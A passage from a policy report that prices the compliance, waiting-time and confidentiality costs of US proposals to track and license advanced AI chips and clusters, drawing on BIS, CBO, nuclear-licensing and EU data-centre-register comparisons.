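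The Act's conditions for signing could cost far more. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud firm that runs its own data centre in Malaysia probably meets most of these conditions already, but a company that sells servers to a Malaysian buyer does not, and could hardly take over the buyer's data centre to qualify. Exporters that sell hardware outright therefore have a realistic choice only between an audit and a timed signal.

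A domestic scheme could let any owner sign for its own chips. That would keep the cost close to the figures above, but the government would rely on the owner's word unless it also did some audits.

### Timed network signals

The delay in a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s.

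The one-off work is writing and testing the software and setting up the servers. The cost per chip depends on how many chips share it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip designer spends $20 million on development and $5 million a year on running the service. That is $10 per chip at the start and $2.50 a year across two million chips, or $200 at the start and $50 a year across 100,000. Even the higher cost is small beside a $40,000 installation. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also expect location checks to be a low-cost way for owners to show that they still have their chips. They give no price and say that cost and operational effects still need study.

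False alarms add a recurring cost. Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails to confirm a chip's location, after allowing the owner reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. No one has published a failure rate for a fleet of any size. If one chip in 1,000 failed its check each month for harmless reasons, and each failure took half an hour to resolve, A would spend $60,000 a year resolving 1,200 failures. B would spend $1,200 a year and C about $40. At a failure rate of 1 percent, each would spend ten times as much.

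The table compares the three methods, assuming one site per operator and two million chips sharing the timing service. It excludes the development cost of $10 per chip.

| Operator | One audit a year | One attestation a year | Timed signals, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100,000 chips | $11,000 | $12,000 | $310,000 |
| B, 2,000 chips | $11,000 | $2,200 | $6,200 |
| C, 64 chips | $9,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

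Audits are cheapest for A because their cost depends mainly on the number of sites, whereas the cost of timed signals rises with the number of chips. For C, a yearly audit would cost about 0.35 percent of the hardware's value, and a timed signal would cost almost nothing. A government could reasonably audit the largest sites and use signals for the rest, except where a data centre has no reliable internet connection.

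Nvidia has already paid for some of the software. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, monitors more than 100,000 chips and is free to customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-US cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If Nvidia enforces the requirement, much of the cost of checking those firms' chips will not count as a cost of the Act.

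The cost of location checks is still somewhat uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), noted that Nvidia gave no start date for its GPU location tool and did not say whether customers must install it on older equipment. Other chip designers would also need their own tools.

A location check that costs $3 a chip each year could easily pay for itself if it shortened a buyer's wait for a licence. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new export rules were adding time-consuming compliance work for honest customers in Malaysia. He said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped get approvals.

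### What the official estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, May 2026). They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. At an average of $240,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million in a full year and $12 million over 2026 to 2031.

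CBO's list does not include inspections abroad or maintaining a record of exported chips. If BIS itself made 100 overseas visits a year at $8,000 each, it would spend another $800,000, a third of the cost of the new staff. BIS could avoid this cost by making exporters do the checks, and CBO may have assumed that it would.

For private companies, CBO said only that the bill's mandates would cost no more than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for private-sector mandates in 2026. The actual cost could be $1 million or $200 million. The finding covers only a narrow duty on companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing an export licence. They would have to give BIS information on request, and CBO expected them to have it already.

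Both figures omit the main expense. Exporters of advanced chips generally need a licence, and the law does not presume that they will get one, so CBO does not count new licence conditions as mandates. If BIS made location checks a condition of exporting, CBO's estimate would exclude their cost. For example, if checks cost $100 a chip on three million licensed exports a year, companies would spend $300 million a year without changing CBO's finding.

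CBO followed the legal definition correctly, but the $214 million figure is not an upper limit on the bill's cost to industry. CBO would probably treat a domestic cluster notice differently. The notice would impose a duty on companies that need no permission today, so CBO would have to count the cost of compliance.

### The dispute over feasibility

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. It also called the security features complex and costly, but gave no figure.

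But in November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could comply. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

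The two accounts may partly concern different requirements. The original Senate text, published by U.S. Congress, would have required location verification on chips within 180 days. SIA issued its statement three weeks before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that also accepted audits and attestations. Stock counts are neither new nor untested, so it is more reasonable to doubt timed signals, especially across millions of chips owned by thousands of companies.

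Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Eighteen days after the interview, the company required a large group of foreign customers to use a location tool. Nvidia probably would not have done so if it thought the method infeasible. The cost remains unclear, because Foster did not report a price and Nvidia has not published what Fleet Intelligence costs to run.

Supporters of the bill have commercial interests too. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report on six companies that wrote in favour of the bill. They specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology and would probably gain business if it passed.

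### The security objection

Any checking function adds software that attackers might exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks could introduce vulnerabilities into the systems that advanced chips power, both in the United States and in allied countries. Nvidia made a broader argument in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it.

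Supporters reply that the bill requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act explicitly forbids both. The bill's June wording is a little weaker. It states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a feature that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. It also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged.

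This answers Nvidia's objection better than the Center's. Location software without a kill switch could still contain an ordinary flaw, and the risk depends on how much access it has to the rest of the machine. Audits and attestations add no software to the chip, so a government that took the Center's objection seriously could rely on them.

The expected cost of attacks on the new software is the chance that attackers exploit it multiplied by the damage they would do, but no one has published an estimate of either. Maintenance is easier to price. If A's $4 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over four years, an hour of its time is worth about $114,000. A security update that stopped the whole cluster for half an hour would cost about $57,000, or nothing extra if A installed it during planned maintenance. For B, the same half hour would cost about $1,100.

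### Building licences into chips

The June text would not lead to on-chip licences, since it does not direct Commerce to require features that could stop a chip working. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. In his November interview, he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips, but he did not say whether the chips themselves would enforce them.

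The cost depends on what the designer has to add. The cheapest approach Ansari describes would adapt counters that H100s already use to track operations and data traffic, although Nvidia designed them for debugging. Another would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The extra silicon would therefore cost little, but the designer would also have to develop and test the blocks and take responsibility if they failed. A $500 million design programme would add $100 to the cost of each chip if the designer sold five million, or $1,000 if it sold only 500,000.

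The most secure approach puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which enforces the rules and inspects everything that enters or leaves the chip. In *Part III* of a series on this hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost would be tolerable if rival countries each insisted on supplying a processor. They use these percentages to illustrate an argument, not to estimate manufacturing cost. At the chip price of $31,250, the overhead would be about $1,560 at 5 percent and $3,125 at 10 percent.

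Someone would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and inspectors on site, secure packaging, and extensive tests on perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If the tests destroyed every sampled device, that would add about $31 to the cost of each chip sold, not counting the inspectors' salaries.

None of this can be added to chips already sold, except perhaps a licence that runs in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. If a government required guarantee hardware on every chip at once, A would have to replace chips that cost $3.1 billion. If the rule covered only new chips, A could switch over during its normal replacement cycle, and the old chips would stay on a registry until their owners retired them. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread,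 a total of five and a half to eight years.

The table compares the price of guarantee hardware with the cost of lost performance, assuming again that hardware loses its value over four years.

| Operator | Guarantee hardware at 5% of chip price | 1% lost performance, per year | One day stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $156 million | $10 million | $2.7 million |
| B | $3.1 million | $200,000 | $55,000 |
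| C | $100,000 | $6,400 | $1,800 |

The 1 percent slowdown is a placeholder. According to Ansari, the published literature does not cover how much performance a chip would lose if a second processor inspected all its traffic. A loss of 5 percent would cost A $50 million a year, which over four years would exceed the price of the guarantee hardware.

### Faults and missed renewals

A missed renewal could stop paid work, unlike a late filing. If each chip needs its own key, the chance that at least one renewal fails rises with the size of the cluster. If each renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, A, with 100,000 chips, has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure each time it renews. With monthly renewals, A would average slightly more than one failure a year, and B would average one in about 40 years.

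A single failure can interrupt a training job that uses the whole cluster, because the chips work in step. Large operators already deal with broken chips by removing them and restarting the job from its last saved state. If each recovery took an hour, A would lose about $137,000 a year, which it could tolerate.

An outage at the authority that issues the keys would be much worse, because it could stop every operator at once. A would lose $2.7 million a day. B's loss of $55,000 covers only the hardware, and B would also owe refunds to customers whose work had stopped.

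A long overlap between keys would prevent most such losses. If a key lasted 30 days and the operator could renew it from day 20, the authority would have ten days to repair a fault before any chip stopped. The drawback is that chips with fresh keys could run for another 30 days after a government ordered a halt. One-day keys would allow a much faster halt, but then even a short outage could shut down every licensed cluster in the country.

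## Pricing licence review: agency staff and waiting time

A cluster licence, unlike a cluster notice, makes the operator wait for an answer. For a large operator, a month's wait can cost thousands of times as much as the paperwork.

### The cost of an idle cluster

The formula for a delay is:

cost of delay = value of idle equipment × (cost of capital + yearly depreciation) × days of delay ÷ 365

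The cost of capital is what the owner pays lenders and investors for the money tied up in the machines, assumed here to be 10 percent a year. Depreciation is the value the machines lose each year, assumed to be 20 percent. Idle chips lose value almost as fast as busy ones, because the release of better chips lowers their price more than wear does.

Operator A's $4 billion cluster would therefore lose about $3.3 million for each day of waiting, or $99 million in 30 days. A year of filing takes 333 hours and costs $33,300, about as much as A would lose in 15 minutes of waiting. B would lose $66,000 a day and about $2 million in 30 days, roughly 60 times its annual filing cost. C would lose $2,100 a day, or $63,000 in 30 days.

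The earlier figure of $2.7 million a day for a stopped cluster assumed a four-year life and left out the cost of capital. Adding 10 percent for capital raises A's loss to $3.8 million a day. The loss could be larger if demand for computing is strong. If A could rent out every chip for $2 an hour, it would forgo $4.8 million a day in revenue, though it would save some electricity. The formula is best read as the cost of owning the machines for a day without using them.

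### Applying before the cluster is ready

The cost of delay should include only the days when a finished cluster sits idle solely because it lacks a licence. Suppose A takes 18 months to build a data centre and connect it to the grid, and applies for the licence on the first day. Even a 300-day review would end long before the chips could run, so it would cost A almost nothing in delay. If A applied 60 days before the site was ready and the review took 90 days, the 30-day delay would cost it $99 million.

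Applying early works best when review times are predictable. If every review took 120 days, A could apply 120 days ahead and lose nothing. If half took 60 days and half took 180, the average would still be 120, but A would lose 60 days half the time, for an expected loss of $99 million. A could avoid this by applying 180 days ahead, if it knew the longest possible wait.

B, a cloud firm adding 2,000 chips to an existing data centre, has less time to plan because it may have to get its licence between ordering the chips and receiving them. If the chips arrived 60 days after B applied and the review took 180 days, they would sit idle for 120 days at a cost of $7.9 million, about a tenth of their price. B could ask the seller to deliver later, but it might lose its place in the queue for chips.

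Applying before buying also limits the damage from a refusal. If A bought its hardware first and had to resell it at a 10 percent loss, a refusal would cost it $400 million. Even a 1 percent chance of refusal would then add $4 million to the expected cost of the licence.

An early application has to describe equipment that the operator may not have chosen yet. If switching to a newer chip restarted the review, A would lose most of the benefit of applying early. The authority could instead license a maximum amount of computing power and let the operator choose the chips.

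The rule should also let construction go ahead during the review. If A needed permission before building, few of its chips would sit idle, but every day of review could delay the opening. With $200 million already committed to land, design and a power connection, the cost of capital would be about $55,000 a day, excluding whatever A lost by finishing later than its rivals.

### How long BIS takes

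The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already reviews exports of advanced chips, so its record is the nearest evidence of how long a cluster licence might take. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023.

The *Procedures for processing license applications* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require it to resolve each application or refer it to the President within 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the steps. BIS has nine days for a first look, and other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to a committee and sometimes to a second, more senior one. The clock stops in a few circumstances,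 such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 of them in early 2026, and 56 percent of those who answered the question reported average reviews of more than 180 days. A third reported more than 300 days. The median was 210 days for firms that sold mainly to China and 135 days for the others, although there were only seven of these other firms.

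Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had licences pending for one to two years. A company counts in these figures even if only one of its applications was delayed, so they do not show how long a typical application takes.

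The surveys probably overstate normal waits. CSIS sent its questionnaire through three industry associations and warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. About two-thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor industry, while the BIS average also covers goods such as firearms and drilling equipment.

But the official average can also leave out long waits, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished. If BIS decided 90 applications in 40 days each and left ten others pending for 300 days, its average would be 40 days. If it then decided those ten, the average would rise to 66 days. Licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That figure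 falls between the two accounts.

The table applies these waits to the three operators, assuming that the whole cluster is ready on the day of the application.

| Days idle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (BIS average, 2023) | $125 million | $2.5 million | $80,000 |
| 62 (BIS average, 2025) | $204 million | $4.1 million | $130,000 |
| 180 | $592 million | $11.8 million | $379,000 |
| 300 | $986 million | $19.7 million | $631,000 |

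A domestic licence would raise fewer questions about foreign buyers, so reviews might be faster than for exports. But the first applicants would face officials who had never reviewed a cluster. Sixty days is a reasonable central assumption for review time, but budget planners should also test 180 days.

### Staff and money

*Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the BIS licensing unit had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent to about 38,000, or from about 114 per post to 174. BIS had no long-term plan for matching staff to workload, and its last bureau-wide effort to write one was in 2016.

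In an investigation carried by Transport Topics in April 2026, Bloomberg reported that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 people had since left, including at least 15 licensing officers. It also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau said closer control had not caused a backlog, and blamed the fall in processed licences on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications.

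In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also linked the delays to lost staff and to Kessler's personal reviews. She compared the 62-day average for 2025 with 38 days in 2023, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown in the official figures came before the departures. Staff losses may still explain the longest waits, especially for applications that BIS has yet to decide.

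The cost of a cluster licence depends on why reviews are slow. If the agency has too few reviewers, paying for more can shorten the wait. But if a senior official wants to see each file, more reviewers will only get files to that official sooner, and the files will still wait there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists $74.2 million for the licensing unit in fiscal 2024. Dividing that by the 30,500 applications processed in 2025 gives a rough cost of $2,400 per application. The true cost to BIS is lower, because the unit also investigates imports and checks compliance with treaties. But the figure leaves out the time of reviewers at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

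A cluster licence would need more specialised staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for $11.7 million to add 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each. If each cluster application took one such expert half a year, 15 applications a year would need seven or eight people and cost $2.3 million. If a lower threshold brought in 1,500 applications a year, they would need 750 people, more than three times as many as the whole licensing unit has, and cost $231 million.

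One day of waiting would cost A as much as employing ten of these experts for a year. A government that hired too few would soon cost applicants far more than it saved. Suppose the office could finish 15 reviews a year but received 18 applications. After three years it would have nine unfinished applications, and a new applicant would wait about seven months for its review to begin.

Little of the new money BIS has requested would go to licence review. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) puts the bureau's budget at $235 million for fiscal 2026 and its request for fiscal 2027 at $450 million. Kessler's testimony shows that most of the increase would go to enforcement, whose budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million. Even the 38 experts would mainly support enforcement cases. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) warns exporters that the extra money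 may not speed up their applications.

The queue may also grow soon, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave some overseas data centres 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If Congress made BIS responsible for cluster licences without giving it separate staff, reviewing them would compete with this queue for staff time.

### What nuclear licensing costs

Nuclear regulation is a mature example of licensing for large facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants $337 for each hour of its reviewers' time, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The rate covers overheads as well as salaries, and comes to about $500,000 a year per reviewer, based on 1,481 productive hours. The NRC set a reduced rate of $154 an hour for advanced reactor applicants.

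A 1,000-hour review of a cluster would cost $337,000 at the full rate. For cluster A, two and a half hours of waiting would cost as much. The review would cost 0.4 percent of the value of cluster B's hardware and 13 percent of the value of cluster C's.

TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming shows how long such reviews can take. The company applied to build the plant in March 2024, after years of preliminary work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application that May, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The NRC's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026) announced the permit on 4 March 2026. The review took nearly two years, even though it finished five months ahead of the original schedule.

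TerraPower's chief executive said the company spent more than a million staff hours preparing its application, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). At $100 an hour, a million hours cost $100 million, about 3,000 times the cost of a year's cluster filing at 333 hours.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Completes Safety Review of Construction Permit Application For Kemmerer Power Station* (2025) gives a review target of no more than 18 months for new advanced reactors. If A's finished cluster waited that long, it would lose $1.8 billion, or 45 percent of what A paid for it. A two-year review is a small part of the life of a reactor, which may run for decades, but chips may be out of date in five years.

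The NRC also had to judge an unfamiliar reactor design whose failure could endanger people nearby, whereas a cluster consists mostly of standard equipment. A reviewer might need to check only who owns the cluster, where it is and how well the owner protects it, which should take weeks. But if the licence depended on whether the AI models trained there would be safe, the review could become as open-ended as a reactor's, with less agreement on what to test.

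The nuclear system is more useful as a model for timing. TerraPower got state approval in January 2025 for the parts of the project outside the NRC's authority, more than a year before the federal construction permit. It must still obtain an operating licence, and the project is expected to be complete in 2030, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The company can therefore apply for that licence while it builds. A cluster licence could work the same way, with a quick check of the owner and site before construction and a final inspection before the machines start.

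### How Canada's firearms registry overran

An agency's own costs can also be much higher than planned. In 1995 Canada's Department of Justice told Parliament that a programme to license gun owners and register their firearms would cost C$119 million. It expected fees to bring in C$117 million, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million.

In December 2002 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that the department now expected to spend about $1 billion by 2004–05 and to collect about $140 million in fees. Her office later reported that the net cost up to March 2005 was $946 million. Parliament ended the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012.

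In Fraser's report, the department explained that it had meant to concentrate on the minority of owners who posed a high risk and make the process easy for everyone else. But it ended up regulating all owners and all their guns closely, which made the programme complicated, expensive and hard to comply with. Several provinces also refused to administer the programme, so the federal government had to do work it had expected them to do. Fraser criticised the department most sharply for not telling Parliament how far costs were rising.

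Each complication was expensive because Canada had to deal with about two million owners and several million guns. An extra question or a common mistake on a form created an enormous amount of work. A cluster licence with 15 applicants could not overrun in that way, but a transfer registry that recorded every chip might, particularly if it accepted paper forms or let each agency add its own questions.

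Gross spending in Canada reached more than eight times the first estimate. If the $12 million that CBO expects BIS to spend on the Chip Security Act grew by the same factor, it would reach about $100 million over several years. A would lose the same amount in one 30-day wait. For a licence covering only the largest clusters, Congress should therefore worry more about slow reviews than about an expensive office. For a registry with hundreds of thousands of small owners, the cost of the office might matter more.

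### Ways to shorten the wait

A government could approve applications automatically if its reviewers missed a deadline. A 30-day limit would cap A's loss at $99 million even if A applied on the day its cluster was ready. The current 90-day rule for exports doesn't cap the loss, because an application not decided in time goes to the President. A bipartisan bill would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*.

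Automatic approval would let some clusters start without a full review, probably when the agency was busiest. Reviewers short of time might also refuse applications or send unnecessary questions to pause the deadline. Automatic approval is less risky for a domestic cluster than for an export, because the government would know where the cluster was and could order it to stop if a later review found a problem. It could not easily recover chips from another country. Clusters already running when the law took effect could likewise continue while their owners waited for a decision.

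The NRC is trying a weaker penalty for delay. Its new rule caps the fees for many reviews, so the agency can't keep billing an applicant when a review runs long. This puts some pressure on reviewers without letting an unreviewed plant open. But it would do little for A, whose review fees would be tiny compared with its losses from waiting.

Licensing the operator once, instead of licensing each cluster, would remove most repeat reviews. If company A built five clusters in three years and each licence left a finished site idle for 30 days, it would lose nearly $500 million. A single licence for the company would cut that loss to $99 million. The government would no longer examine each site before it opened, but it could require notice of every new cluster and inspect some of them afterwards.

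Pre-approval goes further by vetting an operator before it has a particular project. Once approved, the operator could build within agreed limits without waiting for a decision. BIS has a similar arrangement for trusted foreign buyers, called validated end-user authorisation, but in September 2025 it revoked authorisations for chip factories in China, and their suppliers now need licences. An operator that planned around its approved status could likewise lose it suddenly and have to wait for decisions again. The government would also need regular audits, because its assessment of an operator might be years old.

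If the law let the agency keep the fees it charges, it could hire more reviewers without waiting for Congress to increase its budget. A licensing office with a $10 million budget would cost 15 licensees about $670,000 each a year, and A would gladly pay that to save a few hours. Hourly charges alone might not be enough, since they supply less than a quarter of the fees the NRC must collect, and yearly charges on licence holders supply the rest. But an office that depends on a few large companies for its income may be reluctant to upset them. Fees would also fall hardest on small applicants unless they paid less, and the NRC already makes exceptions for small firms and nonprofit educational institutions.

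Extra reviewers will make little difference if each decision still needs a senior official's signature. CSIS recommends letting career staff decide routine, low-risk cases, which would cost nothing and could start immediately. Political leaders would have less control over individual licences, but they could still decide the few applications that raised new questions. CSIS also proposes automatic updates on each application's progress. Several exporters told its researchers that they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to find out the status of their applications.

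## Assessing what registration reveals about a business

Every design, including the cheapest vendor record, would give a government information that operators mostly keep to themselves. Even an operator that files on time and never waits for a licence risks having a rival or a thief see its file. The harm would depend on what the file contains, how much of it outsiders already know and how soon it goes out of date.

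### What each record contains

| Information | Designs that collect it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | All, though vendor records show only purchases | Rivals judging what an operator can train or sell |
| Site | Cluster notice, location checks, cluster licence | Thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services |
| Supplier and order size | Vendor records, transfer registry | Rival chip-makers, and buyers bargaining for the same chips |
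| Customers | Transfer registry, or a licence that names a cluster's users | Rival cloud firms and resellers |
| Expansion plans | Notice of planned clusters, cluster licence | Sellers of land, power and chips, who could raise their prices |
| Training schedule | The 2024 BIS questionnaire, some on-chip licences | Rival developers timing their own releases |

The most dangerous answers under the 2024 proposal would have described how developers protected their models from theft. A thief or a foreign state could use that information to plan a break-in, though a rival could do little with it. A notice limited to chips and sites would leave it out.

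On-chip licences could reveal a training schedule even if the operator filed no forms. If each key covered a million chip-hours, Operator A's 100,000 chips would use one up in ten hours at full load and in 20 hours at half load. The authority that issued the keys could therefore tell when a large job began and ended from how often the operator needed a new key. Keys that last a fixed number of days would show only that the chips were still in use.

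### What outsiders can already see

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment on a roof gives a fair idea of the power used inside. A's cluster would draw between 70 and 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A rival that estimated the site's power at 140 megawatts and assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip would get A's chip count right without any leak. But if A had installed newer chips that needed twice the power, the rival's estimate would be double the true number. The main new risk to A from registration is therefore that it could expose the type of chip, the network layout and any plans that have not yet reached the building site.

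B has more to lose in proportion to its size. Its 2,000 chips might fill part of a rented hall, where satellite images could not distinguish them from a bank's servers, and almost everything in its file would be new to a rival. C has little to hide, since universities often describe their clusters on their own websites. Public tracking also varies between large companies. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Epoch AI hosts, covers Meta much better than Apple, so the same leak would reveal more about Apple.

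Governments will soon know more whether or not they create a registry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A would be listed, but B would not. The federal government should then already know that A's site exists and roughly how much power it draws, so a cluster notice would not expose either fact to it.

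### How a record could get out

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential business information, and other statutes can bar release. An agency would probably refuse to hand over a company's chip inventory. The requester could still sue, and the company might want its own lawyers in the case. A hundred hours of outside counsel at $500 an hour would cost $50,000, which is more than the cost of a year of filing that takes 333 hours.

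A leak is more likely to come through other agencies. BIS conducts its industrial surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, and each agency that receives a copy has to protect it. If five agencies held the file and each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2.5 percent.

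A central registry also lets an intruder steal every company's secrets in a single breach. Ordinary mistakes could expose secrets too, though on a smaller scale. When BIS asked for comments on its 2024 proposal, it told companies to start the names of confidential files with "BC" and public ones with "P". BIS would treat a file with neither prefix as public, so a company that forgot to add "BC" could have made its own secrets public.

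A licensing official who moves to industry may remember which firms were expanding, even after returning every document. Nearly a fifth of BIS's licensing staff had recently left by April 2026. A one-year ban on joining a regulated company would give most firms' plans time to become outdated, but it would make recruitment harder. If eight technical experts at $308,000 each demanded 10 percent more to accept the ban, the ban would cost about $250,000 a year.

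Foreign governments can require the same information as a condition of doing business, and a US confidentiality law would not bind them. If A had clusters in four countries with similar registries, its secrets would be only as safe as the least secure of those registries. An international registry would raise the same problem unless each government kept its own files and shared only what the others needed.

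### The protection offered in 2024

According to the Federal Register text, BIS would have treated all answers as business confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section forbids publication or disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The exception is broad, and the proposal described no procedure for warning a company before the President used it. A company could reasonably rely on section 705 to keep its answers from competitors and journalists unless the government wanted to release them.

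BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, but planned to receive the first notification by ordinary email. CCIA objected and asked for a safer channel, security rules that would be made public, and a commitment to collect no more data than necessary. It also wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from FOIA.

The complaint about email is the stronger of the two. Section 705 already bars disclosure, so an explicit exemption would mainly discourage lawsuits, though it would cost nothing to add. BIS would have decided later how companies should send their detailed answers, and might have chosen something safer than email. But a company's first email would already have disclosed any cluster it planned for the next six months, which is what a chip seller or landowner would most like to know. If a secure portal cost $500,000 a year and 15 companies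 split the cost, each would pay about $33,000, doubling its filing cost. BIS already takes export licence applications online, so the extra cost could be much lower.

### Europe's data-centre database

The European Union has a working register with a similar secrecy rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough to power roughly 360 to 710 H100s on the assumptions used earlier. B would have to report if it were in Europe, and C would not.

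By 15 May each year, an operator must report the site's owner, municipality, opening date and floor area, the power rating of its equipment and the energy it used. The operator must also describe the backup for power and cooling, which might be useful to a saboteur. The regulation does not require a chip count, but anyone who knew that a building held only AI servers could estimate one from the power rating.

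The Commission can see the figures for every site, and each member state can see those for its own territory. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reproduces a typical result, the average share of renewable energy by country.

Industry helped shape the secrecy rule. In a 2023 draft, the European Commission (2023) already planned to publish the database in aggregated form. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed identical articles classifying all information on individual sites as confidential. The final text used their wording almost unchanged, which gave officials grounds to refuse freedom-of-information requests as well. The Commission says confidentiality was always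 part of its proposal.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and several cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful", according to Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026). The journalism group Lighthouse Reports has since filed a complaint under the convention, according to Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026).

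Sources told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission privately defends secrecy by arguing that operators might stop reporting if it published their figures. But by April 2026 only 36 percent of eligible data centres, about 770, had filed, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data reliable. Perhaps even fewer operators would have filed without the secrecy rule, but the rule has not been enough to make operators comply.

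Part of the difficulty is that businesses want to keep information from each other. In a colocation data centre, tenants install their own equipment in a shared building, and the landlord has to report on all of it. The regulation lets landlords collect tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system, but a month before the first deadline the Commission had not explained how to set one up, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). In March 2026 the Commission proposed relaxing landlords' duties further, partly because tenants considered the data commercially sensitive, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). A chip registry could avoid this problem by having tenants file directly with the government.

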